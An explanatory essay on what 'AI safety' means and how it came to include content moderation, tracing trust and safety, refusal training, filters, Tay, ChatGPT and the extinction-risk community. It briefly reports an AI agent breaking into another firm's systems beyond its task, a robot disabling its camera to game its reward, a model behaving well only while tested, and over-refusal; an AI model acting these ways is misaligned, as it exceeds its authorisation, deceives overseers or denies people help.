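# What "AI safety" means, and how it relates to content moderation

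## Five kinds of harm, and what content moderation is

AI safety is a field of research, engineering and policy that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. People in the field work at universities, AI companies, charities and government institutes, on subjects that range from the theory of machine goals to rules about who may train a large model. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), reports that no consensus has emerged on what makes a research topic part of the field.

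Definitions of AI safety differ widely. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), for whom the "AI Safety Problem" is that sufficiently advanced AI may threaten human survival or permanently disempower humanity. *AEGIS* (2024), a paper on software that screens chatbot prompts and responses, uses the word more narrowly ("we use safety to indicate content safety"). *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) defines the safety of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text or images, as "reducing potentially harmful outputs". Its worked example is an image generator, for which it lists sexually explicit, violent and hateful pictures as harms.

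A researcher trying to prevent human extinction and an engineer tuning the filter that stops a chatbot from swearing can both say they work on AI safety, and each uses the phrase as their colleagues do. It is not obvious whether they work on different parts of one subject or on two subjects with the same name.

### Concept and conception

In cases like this, philosophers distinguish a concept, which is a general idea that people share, from a conception, which is one worked-out version of it. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Concepts and Conceptions* (2004), an introduction for law students, uses justice as an example. Some people think justice is a matter of counting everyone's welfare equally, and others think it is a matter of respecting basic rights. They share the concept and hold rival conceptions, so they have something to argue about. But if one lawyer uses "cause" to mean legal cause and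 another uses it to mean cause in fact, they are using one word for two concepts, and their argument ends once they notice this.

The extinction researcher and the filter engineer may both use "AI safety" to mean "preventing harm from AI" but disagree about which harms matter. In that case they hold rival conceptions of AI safety, and one may be better. Or they may, like the lawyers, mean different things by the term, in which case they only need separate words.

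The Lexicon traces the distinction to Gallie (1955), who thought that some concepts involve "endless disputes about their proper uses" (*Essentially Contested Concepts*). The political philosopher John Rawls made the distinction famous without adopting Gallie's pessimism. He defended one conception of justice as the best, which leaves open that people might one day agree. People could also come to agree about what "AI safety" means, since nothing about the phrase suggests that the dispute has to be endless.

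Brun (2022), in *Re-engineering contested concepts*, sets out several limits to what the distinction can do. Two theorists may share only a broader idea than the one they are discussing. If one means direct democracy and the other means representative democracy, their shared use of the word "democracy" can hide the fact that they are discussing different things. "Preventing harm from AI" might be a broad idea of this kind, covering both extinction research and swearing filters as separate things. Brun also points out that people who seem to describe a concept are often proposing one. Critics complained that Rawls had misdescribed justice, which traditionally meant giving each person their due, but Brun thinks it fairer to read Rawls as recommending a use of the word. Definitions of AI safety may also be proposals that look like descriptions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make their recommendation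 openly, arguing that the field should include all research aimed at reducing harm from AI.

They also borrow the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between the concept people think they are applying and the concept that governs how they use the word in practice. Suppose the organiser of a safety workshop says that AI safety means reducing all harm from AI, but rejects every paper on biased algorithms as off topic. The concept the organiser applies is narrower than the one they state. A published definition is therefore only part of the evidence about what someone means by AI safety.

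### Five kinds of harm

It helps to sort harms by how they come about, leaving aside for the moment which of them deserve the word "safety".

Unreliability is the failure of a system to do its intended task correctly across the conditions of use, without any attack or ill intent. One example is a chatbot that gives misleading medical advice. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* highlights this failure in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI. According to the summary, no combination of current methods eliminates such failures entirely. Some writers center the definition of AI safety on this kind of harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm, focusing on "non-adversarial environments",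 where nobody is trying to make the system fail.

Misuse is a person deliberately using an AI system to do harm, for instance to work out how to make a dangerous pathogen. The system may work perfectly, and a more reliable one would help the misuser more. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 consensus statement in which the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned that AI's improvement at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. The 2026 safety report, as Inside Privacy summarises it, is more cautious and finds substantial uncertainty about how much these capabilities raise the real-world risk, because producing a weapon also involves practical barriers. The two statements are compatible, since expertise is one obstacle among several.

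Autonomy risk is harm from an AI system acting on its own beyond what people authorised. It arises mainly with agents, which are AI systems that carry out sequences of actions, such as running programs or sending messages, with little supervision. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing a task that didn't require it. The extreme case is loss of control. According to a summary of the 2026 report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, this means that at least one system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is expensive or even impossible. Experts differ greatly on how likely this is, and some call it implausible.

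The same account connects loss of control with alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users intend. This definition concerns what a system tries to do, not how well it does it, so an aligned system can still make mistakes and a misaligned one can be very competent. The definition also doesn't settle which expression of people's intentions a system should follow. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) ask whether it should follow people's goals, interests, values, expressed preferences or the preferences their behaviour reveals, since these can conflict, and how far it should follow individuals or a group.

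"Autonomy" can also mean a person's independence, which is easy to confuse with the sense above. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a chapter on "Risks to human autonomy", and a list of harms by Weidinger and colleagues, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini reproduce, includes "autonomy harms", which occur when users rely too much on a model. Someone who can no longer make a decision without consulting a chatbot has lost some autonomy in this sense, even if the chatbot has only done what its makers authorised.

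Security breaches are harms from attackers who get into, subvert or steal an AI system. Thieves might copy a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. With the weights and enough computing power, they can run the model themselves without any of the company's filters. AI security is the usual name for protection against such attacks. Governments have lately also used the name for protecting the nation from attacks that use AI, which is much closer to preventing misuse.

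Harms from speech are caused by what a system says or shows, such as abuse, falsehoods, or encouragement of self-harm. The standard example is a chatbot that writes a racial slur. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* distinguishes between harmful content that a system generates accidentally in response to a neutral request and harmful content that someone deliberately tries to obtain. The same slur can therefore result from an unreliable system in one conversation and from misuse in another.

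The kinds of harm overlap in other ways too. A chatbot can produce instructions for growing a pathogen, just as it can produce a slur. The slur hurts the person who reads it, while the instructions hurt nobody until someone acts on them. A text filter processes both as text, which is one reason people confuse the two kinds of harm.

The five kinds of harm do not cover all of AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including both unreliability and loss of control) and systemic risks, which include effects on the labour market. A worker who loses a job to a machine that does it well has suffered none of the five kinds of harm. The report has headings for criminal uses of AI-generated content and for the manipulation of people, but none for offensive speech as such.

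### Content moderation, and trust and safety

Content moderation, which is older than chatbots, means deciding under a policy which speech or images a service allows, limits or removes. The European Union's Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, defines it as what online intermediaries do, by machine or by hand, to find and deal with material from users ("recipients of the service") that is illegal or breaks the intermediary's terms. The measures listed in the Act include removing a post, ranking it lower, stopping it from earning money, and suspending the account behind it.

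The definition assumes that someone other than the company wrote the material, and so does the Act's rule on liability. Under that rule, a hosting service is not liable for illegal content that users store with it as long as it doesn't know about the content, or promptly removes it or cuts off access after finding out. A chatbot's reply fits these provisions badly because the user provides the question but the company's own system writes the answer.

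People nonetheless use the term for both. *Bridging Today and the Future of Humanity* (2024) describes content moderation for AI as the use of fixed rules, machine-learning classifiers and human overseers to check what users type and what the model produces. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) summarises an earlier study, which found that the moderation policies of generative AI products typically forbid certain inputs and outputs and provide for detecting them and acting against users who break the rules. Social media companies do much the same. The policies also describe training the model to refuse harmful requests, which has no equivalent on social media because a platform cannot retrain its users. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* also finds that platforms with built-in AI tools take more responsibility for what those tools produce than for users' posts in general.

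The people who moderate platforms belong to a profession called trust and safety, which writes and enforces the platforms' policies. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *What We Do* describes teams that work out which content and behaviour are appropriate on a service. The association grew out of a 2018 conference on content moderation in Santa Clara, California. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) calls removing, labelling and limiting harmful content a mainstay of the work, which algorithms and human reviewers share. It says the profession also depends on slow, expert investigations.

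For *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current and former trust and safety professionals. They argue that trust and safety has always been more than content moderation and that most people who work in it are not moderators. The work extends to marketplaces, dating apps, gig work and location trackers, where a stalker or swindler may harm someone without any offending post. "Safety" in the profession's name means that users come to no harm through the service, not that a machine works properly or stays under control.

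### Refusal training and content filters

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Further training turns it into a chatbot that answers questions and follows instructions. The chatbot writes a new answer each time, so its makers cannot read the answers in advance and remove the bad ones. They mostly rely on two methods instead.

Refusal training changes the chatbot's own weights so that it is likely to decline requests that a policy prohibits. Trainers show it examples of such refusals, or reward it for answers that human or automated judges prefer. A content filter is a separate model that checks the user's message, the chatbot's reply or both against a policy, and blocks or flags violations. *AEGIS* explains that the filter needs a list of risk categories, with guidance on what violates each one and what similar content is harmless.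 If someone asks for a racist joke, refusal training should make the chatbot decline. If the chatbot writes the joke anyway, a filter on its replies can still block the joke before the user sees it.

Both methods can also err in the other direction, through over-refusal, which means declining or blocking a harmless request, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose. *Bridging Today and the Future of Humanity* describes a model that always answers that it cannot help as "completely safe but useless". Such a model is safe only in the sense that it produces no unsafe outputs. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* measures safety in this sense, by the percentage of a model's outputs that are unsafe, and suggests aiming for a safe share above a chosen threshold. A model that refuses everything would pass any such test, and its score would not reflect that it would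 leave a patient in an emergency without help.

### Seven test cases

Definitions of AI safety are easy to agree with in the abstract. Brun suggests that people who disagree about a concept may be able to avoid talking past each other without a common definition if they agree on some clear instances. For example, everyone counts Sweden as a democracy and North Korea as undemocratic. With AI safety, people dispute even the clear instances, but a fixed set of cases at least shows where two people disagree.

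1. A driving system crashes. The car's software fails to recognise a pedestrian and hits her. This is plain unreliability, and it involves no speech at all.
2. A chatbot helps a novice towards a pathogen. Someone with no laboratory training asks for instructions and gets usable ones. This is misuse, and how much harm follows depends on everything else the novice would still have to manage.
3. An agent breaks into another firm's systems. Its operators gave it a task and did not authorise the break-in. For them it is a case of autonomy risk, while the firm on the receiving end has an ordinary intrusion to deal with.
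4. Thieves copy a model's weights. This is a security breach in which the model itself does nothing wrong, or indeed anything.
5. A chatbot writes a racial slur. The harm is from speech, and perhaps one person reads it.
6. A chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager. This too is harm from speech, but the result may be a death. Anyone inclined to treat speech harms as a matter of manners has to say something about this case.
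7. A hiring model marks down women. It has learned from a company's past decisions and gives women's applications lower scores than equally good ones from men.

The hiring model fits the five kinds least well. Nobody misused or attacked it, it did only what its owners asked, and its output wasn't offensive. It was unreliable if its task was to find the best candidates, but it may have been reliable if its task was to reproduce the company's past decisions. Bristow and colleagues consider it a euphemism to call biased decisions about someone's job prospects "misalignment". They object equally to reserving the word "safety" for human extinction, because that implies discrimination isn't a safety issue for the people it affects.

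## How content filtering came to be called AI safety

Before chatbots were capable enough to need filtering, people used the word "safety" for two different things. Researchers who worried about machines far more intelligent than humans used it to mean keeping such machines from doing harm. Companies that ran auctions, chat rooms and social networks used it to mean protecting their customers from one another. The two groups had little to do with each other until they both began working on language models.

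### From Friendly AI to accidents

In 2000 the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity that hoped to build a machine that was more intelligent than any human and treated people well. He called such a machine "Friendly AI". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and human extinction, quotes his "default scenario", in which the first AI able to rewrite itself has, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Yudkowsky wanted to know how far a Friendly AI would use that power, and why.

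Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, began describing the problem in the language of engineering. In his 2011 paper *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, he called attempts to let machines make ethical decisions misguided and proposed "a new science of safety engineering for intelligent artificial agents". He challenged other scientists to build systems that could prove they were safe even while repeatedly improving themselves. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which he wrote with Fox, then tied the new science to Yudkowsky's project by calling for systems with human-friendly values. It also rejected proposals to limit the damage by constraining an AI's behaviour, which is roughly what a content filter does.

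The Singularity Institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it too adopted the engineers' language. MIRI (2014) drew on a 2010 US Air Force report to discuss "AI safety engineering". According to the report, people could already build highly autonomous systems but could not certify most of them, because they lacked suitable ways to check that the systems would work as intended.

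Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, brought the subject to ordinary machine learning. They wrote about accidents, by which they meant harm that nobody intended and that comes from a badly designed system, and sorted them by where the design goes wrong. Their running example is an office cleaning robot:

- The designer may give it the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for speed may knock over a vase, and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own camera.
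- The designer may have a good way to judge the robot's work but be unable to afford it often. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the owner about every object.
- The objective may be right and the learning may still go wrong. The robot may experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or carry habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous.

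No one in these examples intends harm. The paper lists privacy, fairness, security, transparency, economic policy and "abuse" (its word for misuse) separately as related problems, but doesn't include offensive speech. Amodei and colleagues also thought that systems which only output recommendations, "such as speech systems", had relatively limited potential to cause harm. They probably meant speech recognition, but a chatbot that only outputs words can still cause harm, for example by encouraging a suicidal teenager.

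The paper gives a practical reason for choosing this subject, saying that talk of superintelligence had made discussion of accidents needlessly speculative, while problems in current systems were ready for experiments. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a blog post by a founding research director of the UK government's AI institute, offers a more political explanation. It says that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their work look legitimate, by widening it to include things like "making self-driving cars not crash". The post presents this as its author's own view of colleagues' motives. Both explanations could be true, since a researcher can want respectability as well as experiments.

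Not everyone adopted the wider meaning. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) still described AI safety as focused on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, and named *Concrete Problems* as the field's landmark paper. Hendrycks and colleagues published another influential list of problems, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that their idea of safety was wider. It included resistance to attackers, the monitoring of systems, and dangers in the surrounding world such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, but none of the list's four headings was about rude or hateful language.

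### Safety on platforms

The term "trust and safety" goes back to online auctions. *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, by Cryst, Grossman and colleagues, cites an early use in a 1999 eBay press release, which announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program". The program offered customer support and easy access to escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. "Trust" meant trust among users and between users and eBay, and "safety" meant the users' safety. In 2002 eBay put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a "Rules, Trust and Safety" team that looked for fraud before any money changed hands.

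Volunteers and site owners had been deleting abusive comments and blocking spammers for years before that, as TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* recounts. The early professional teams mostly dealt with fraud, spam and malicious software. According to TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, their role grew with social media in the mid-2000s, when users posted huge amounts of material and the teams began writing rules for it. The priorities of the journal that Cryst and colleagues launched show what "safety" had come to cover. They include child exploitation, self-harm, terrorism, hate speech, harassment, fraud and disinformation.

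Commercial interests shaped this kind of safety from early on. Guarna (2026) argues in *From the virtual community to “Trust and Safety”* that eBay developed central control over its users in response to corporate pressures as it grew from a startup into a public company. Citron and Waldman say in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* that American technology companies spent decades pointing to their moderation practices to resist accountability for abuse by users.

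Cryst and colleagues define trust and safety as the study of how people abuse the internet to cause real harm, "often using products the way they are designed to work". When someone sends a threat through a messaging app, for example, the app is working as designed. This is almost the opposite of what Amodei and colleagues call an accident. Their robot has no malicious user and causes harm by doing something its designer didn't intend.

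### Tay and its successors

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant for Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce had 40 million users, so the company had reason for optimism. eWeek reported that within hours Tay was repeating racially and politically charged remarks and then producing its own. Microsoft took Tay offline and apologised for its "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Vanian (2016) covered the apology two days after the launch in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

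Microsoft had stress-tested Tay, fitted it with filters and studied how people used it. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Tay's failure was a safety problem under both definitions, because hostile users abused a public service, as they do on any platform, and a badly designed learning system did something its makers never intended. *Concrete Problems* came out three months later.

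*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016; the second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, looks like a joke) includes Tay, a chatbot that turned abusive on Twitter, in a timeline of AI failures. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker considered safety failures in narrow systems about as serious as ordinary cybersecurity failures and thought failures of general AI would be fundamentally different. But they used the name "AI safety" for both, which put abusive chatbots in the same subject as uncontrolled superintelligence.

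Language models linked AI safety more closely to content moderation. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible paragraphs, because people might misuse it to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Platform moderators were already removing this kind of material.

Meanwhile, researchers at Facebook, which had a very large moderation operation, had started using "safety" to describe whether a chatbot's conversation was inoffensive. Their 2020 paper *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* tried two main approaches to offensive conversation. One was a separate classifier that detected unsafe messages and had the bot change the subject. The other was to train the bot itself on safer replies. These are early versions of the content filter and of refusal training. A follow-up paper in 2021 gave the name "Tay effect"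 to the problem of a bot that starts the offensive talk itself. By this point, some researchers were applying the platform sense of "safety" to a machine's own words, and this usage didn't depend on any theory about superintelligence.

### The harmless assistant

Human-feedback training brought the two groups' work together. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*, wanted to train systems on goals that were hard to write as a formula. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour and asked which was better. A second model learned to predict these choices, and the researchers trained the system to behave in ways that model predicted people would prefer. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

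This method directly addressed the first kind of accident, in which the designer writes down the wrong objective. But it works for anything that raters can compare. If they prefer a polite paragraph to an insulting one, training makes the model write more politely.

OpenAI applied the technique to language models, and in January 2022 it made the resulting InstructGPT models the default in its paid service. The company said this was the first time its alignment research had gone into its product. The technique came out of safety research, but OpenAI also had a good commercial reason to use it, because it made the product better. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Customers wanted a model that followed instructions and didn't embarrass them.

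By then Amodei and Olah had left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic. In December 2021 Anthropic researchers published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which proposed that an aligned assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". A harmless assistant would not be offensive or discriminatory, and it would politely refuse to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. This put offensive language and help with dangerous acts under one word and one training goal. Safety researchers worked on offensive language because they hoped to learn on a present-day chatbot how to make later, more capable systems do what people want, hence the "laboratory" in the title.

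In April 2022 Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes how the training worked. In some conversations crowdworkers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful of two replies. In others they tried to provoke it into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful reply, so that the researchers could train the model to avoid such replies. The researchers largely let the crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful. The two aims conflicted because evasive replies scored well on harmlessness but weren't helpful.

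In December 2022 Anthropic replaced much of the human judgement about harm with a model that criticised replies according to written principles. One of its instructions was to look for anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". Some of the people who wrote this instruction were seriously worried about losing control of AI, but a moderator at a social network could have written it too.

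### ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion 2.0

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks millions of people had used a chatbot that refused some requests. The announcement described the ability to "reject inappropriate requests" as a feature. The content filter behind these refusals had categories for hate, self-harm, sexual material and violence, much like a social network's, but none for pathogens.

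In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported for *Time* that OpenAI had used outsourced workers in Kenya to make ChatGPT less toxic. He says that OpenAI copied the "playbook of social media companies like Facebook", in a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Manual removal of harmful text to train AI models* (2023). Workers labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, and a detector learned from the labels to recognise similar material. Perrigo calls the result a "safety system". *Time* also ran the story under a headline about the workers "Who Made ChatGPT Safer", where "safer" means less toxic.

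OpenAI hired people from content moderation as well as adopting its methods. Dave Willner, who ran OpenAI's trust and safety team from early 2022 to mid-2023, had earlier helped write Facebook's content rules.

Content filtering also came to be called "safety" in image generators. Stability AI released an image generator called Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a "safety checker" that blanked out unsuitable images. Outside researchers reverse-engineered the checker and found that it checked for sexual content but not for violence or gore. It was also easy to remove, since anyone could download the model and delete the filter from the code.

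Stability AI therefore filtered the training data for version 2.0, released six days before ChatGPT, so that the model would learn little about drawing naked bodies. Each picture in the collection had a score called "punsafe", an estimate of the probability that it was "unsafe", meaning pornographic. The company discarded every picture that scored above 0.1. Users complained, partly about censorship and partly because the model had become bad at drawing people. The filter had also removed many innocent photographs of them. Stability AI's chief executive defended the filter, arguing that an open model able to draw both children and nudity could produce images of child abuse. Two weeks after releasing version 2.0, the company released version 2.1, which it had trained further with the threshold raised to 0.98.

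Some people in the older field were already annoyed by the confusion between content filtering and AI safety two months before ChatGPT came out. LessWrong's *Censorship*, an index of posts on that subject from a forum where many of Yudkowsky's readers discuss AI, lists one from September 2022 titled "Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage". The writer, who used the name Yitz, feared that people who disliked the filters would come to dismiss work on extinction as well.

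### Who does the work

At the large AI companies, the people who work on extinction risk and the people who work on chatbot refusals have mostly sat in different teams, with some exchange between them. In December 2023, OpenAI said that its Safety Systems team dealt with misuse of current products such as ChatGPT, its Superalignment team worked on the safety of future superintelligent models, and its Preparedness team tracked the emerging risks of the most advanced models. It dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024. Google DeepMind had a similar division. In 2024, its AGI Safety and Alignment team described its subject as existential risk and said that a sister team handled safety training for the Gemini chatbot.

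Research staff have tended to insist on the difference between AI safety and content filtering. Christiano, whose work did much to make refusal training possible, warned in December 2022 against equating alignment with how companies use it. But people keep changing how they use the labels. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* reports a recent conversation with a researcher who said "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

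The division has since become less clear. Anthropic's August 2025 account of its Safeguards team describes a group that writes the rules for using its chatbot Claude, advises on training, tests new models and runs filters on live conversations. This is recognisably trust and safety work, and some of it concerns self-harm and elections. But the company also uses techniques from its safety researchers to build filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research there, listed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism among his achievements when he resigned in February 2026.

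OpenAI has moved somewhat in the other direction. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised for a new head of Preparedness, the team set up to watch for catastrophe. He mentioned both chatbots' growing ability to find security flaws and their effect on users' mental health. In 2023, mental health would have fallen under a different part of the company.

### Which meaning came first

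Yampolskiy has the best-known claim to having coined the phrase "AI safety", though it is others who make the claim. The University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* says that he "literally coined the term", and the Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term “AI safety”* (2025) traces it to the 2011 paper. Neither source is independent, since the university employs him and the foundation was giving him an award. Someone may well have used the phrase earlier, because it is such an obvious combination of words. Yampolskiy himself credited other researchers with concrete work going back to 1998.

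Still, early academic writing on "AI safety" was mainly about machines that might become uncontrollably powerful. For this reason, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* treats self-driving cars as a later addition to the term. It adds that people then had to popularise the clumsier "AI existential safety" to recover the narrower meaning. This is probably correct about how the phrase was used.

Some critics see existential risk as a late addition to AI safety, and a case of what psychologists call concept creep. They are comparing AI safety with the much older discipline of making aircraft, factories and medical equipment safe. People had applied that discipline to AI before 2011, in work that did not depend on superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues mention a proposal, made more than twenty years before their paper, to formalise Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm humans, and a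 successful effort to verify the US government's aircraft collision avoidance system. Fox and Das's book *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications*, published in 2000, was largely about medicine.

The engineering idea is older, but there is a better case for using the phrase "AI safety" in its catastrophic sense. The platform meaning of "safety" dates from 1999 or earlier, before Yampolskiy's paper, but for about two decades it referred to what people did to each other online. Applying it to machine output became common only with the chatbots of around 2020, and most of the public first encountered that use in ChatGPT's refusals.

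## The view that AI safety is about catastrophe

People who hold this view use "AI safety" to mean preventing very large harms, mainly from AI systems more capable than today's. Most of them are thinking of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) took this aim for granted when it asked experts in the field which research would reduce existential risk the most, and what people had done "to prevent the catastrophe" in a world that survived.

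The fear that machines could cause a catastrophe predates the field of AI safety. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the more efficient machines became, the closer they came to dominating people.

### What they expect to go wrong

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, set out the usual argument in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). The argument is that people will build machines much more intelligent than themselves, and that these machines will act on their own to pursue large-scale goals. Those goals will conflict with human ones, so the machines will end up controlling humanity's future.

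Any of these steps could fail. The conflict of goals sounds the strangest, since nobody would build it in on purpose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated it with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. In the version retold on *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, the machine, which is indifferent rather than evil, starts killing people to make more paperclips.

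MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, holds the starkest version of this view. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, literally everyone will die.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a charity in San Francisco, worries about misuse as well as autonomy risk, which is MIRI's main worry. Its one-sentence statement of May 2023, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its researchers' overview of catastrophic risks from the same year also covers terrorists who use AI, countries that race each other to develop it, and careless organisations. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, and two co-authors, discusses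 at length how to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands.

They also disagree about what to do. *aog's Shortform*, a forum post, distinguishes people around MIRI, who think catastrophe is likely and want to pause or stop AI development, from people around Anthropic and the testing organisation METR, who work on safety techniques for existing kinds of AI system.

### The case for reserving the word

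Engineers have made many things safe by learning from failures. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause, and manufacturers change the next plane. If an AI takes control of the world, nobody will be able to investigate. Work to prevent this has to succeed before the first disaster, which is a good reason to treat it as a special kind of safety work.

The loss would be so large that even a fairly small probability of it matters. In December 2022 Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as extinction at around 10 to 20 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Even if that probability is a hundred times too high, the expected toll is eight million, several times the number of people who die on the world's roads each year.

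The weak point of this argument is the 10 per cent figure, which is a considered guess because there are no past superintelligences to count. Multiplying a guess by the world's population makes almost any risk look enormous. Someone who thinks the true figure is one in a billion gets eight expected deaths and can reasonably worry more about cars.

Holders of this view also argue that too few people work on the problem. Customers, insurers and courts pressure carmakers to protect pedestrians, but courts could not hold an AI company liable after human extinction. A company that takes the risk also keeps the profit, while everyone shares the danger. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who studies the AI safety community, told Overthink that the community "wasn't that big" when she started in 2022, though it was very well funded.

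This argument has weakened as the community has succeeded. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the assumptions behind existential risk, mentions that the president of the European Commission echoed the CAIS warning in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people to voice the worry, became chair of a working group on the Commission's code of practice for AI.

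Preventing catastrophe may also need its own methods. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists three lines of research that grew out of *Concrete Problems*: alignment, control (constraining a system's harmful behaviour) and interpretability (examining the obscure mechanisms inside a model). A sufficiently capable AI may be harder to test than a car's brakes, because it might detect the test and behave well until it is over. Christiano expected honesty to become harder to train and more important once AI systems make claims that people can't check. Still, methods invented to prevent catastrophe can have other uses. For example, someone might use interpretability to find out why a hiring model marks down women.

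The argument most directly about the word "safety" is that if it covers everything, it doesn't direct attention to any particular problem. Suppose an AI company announces that 200 of its staff work on safety, but 190 of them tune filters for swearing. The announcement is true in the broad sense of "safety", but it may wrongly reassure a politician who is worried about extinction.

*From paperclips to bombs* offers some evidence that attention on LessWrong shifted towards tangible AI risks after ChatGPT's release, and again by a smaller amount after GPT-4's. The study covered 884 posts about AI risk and alignment, published in the year before and the year after ChatGPT came out. A program scored how close each post was in meaning to two sets of example sentences written for the study. One set had 32 sentences about abstract risks, such as tiny robots taking the Earth apart to make paperclips,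 and the other had 32 about tangible risks, such as users tricking ChatGPT into producing harmful content.

Someone who fears dilution might see this as an example, because these people care most about extinction. But most authors wrote about both kinds of risk, so the forum didn't split into camps. The measurement is rough, because people checked the program's sorting on only 40 posts, and a post about tricking ChatGPT may really be about why a more powerful system would be hard to control.

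Irreversibility, neglect and the need for special methods are reasons to work on catastrophe, but not to reserve the term "AI safety" for that work. Cancer is deadly and needs special methods, but treating other diseases is still called medicine. Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticise narrowing the term. Only the fear of dilution supports doing so, and a more specific name for work on catastrophe would address that fear just as well.

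### A community with its own culture

People who work on catastrophic risks from AI often belong to a community as well as a field. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how this community sustains itself. They looked at four ways its members recruit people or produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

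They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", which has shared values and ways of producing knowledge. These groups include effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists, who think the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. The community's members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and its recruiting and research reinforce each other.

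In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed explained how the study began. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to such causes through his FTX Future Fund. Some computer science professors used the money to buy a term off teaching and didn't look into the ideas behind the grant. Ahmed asked her co-authors why the study would still matter if the community had dissolved within a year. Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt and the fund closed, but by 2024 she thought the community was bigger than ever.

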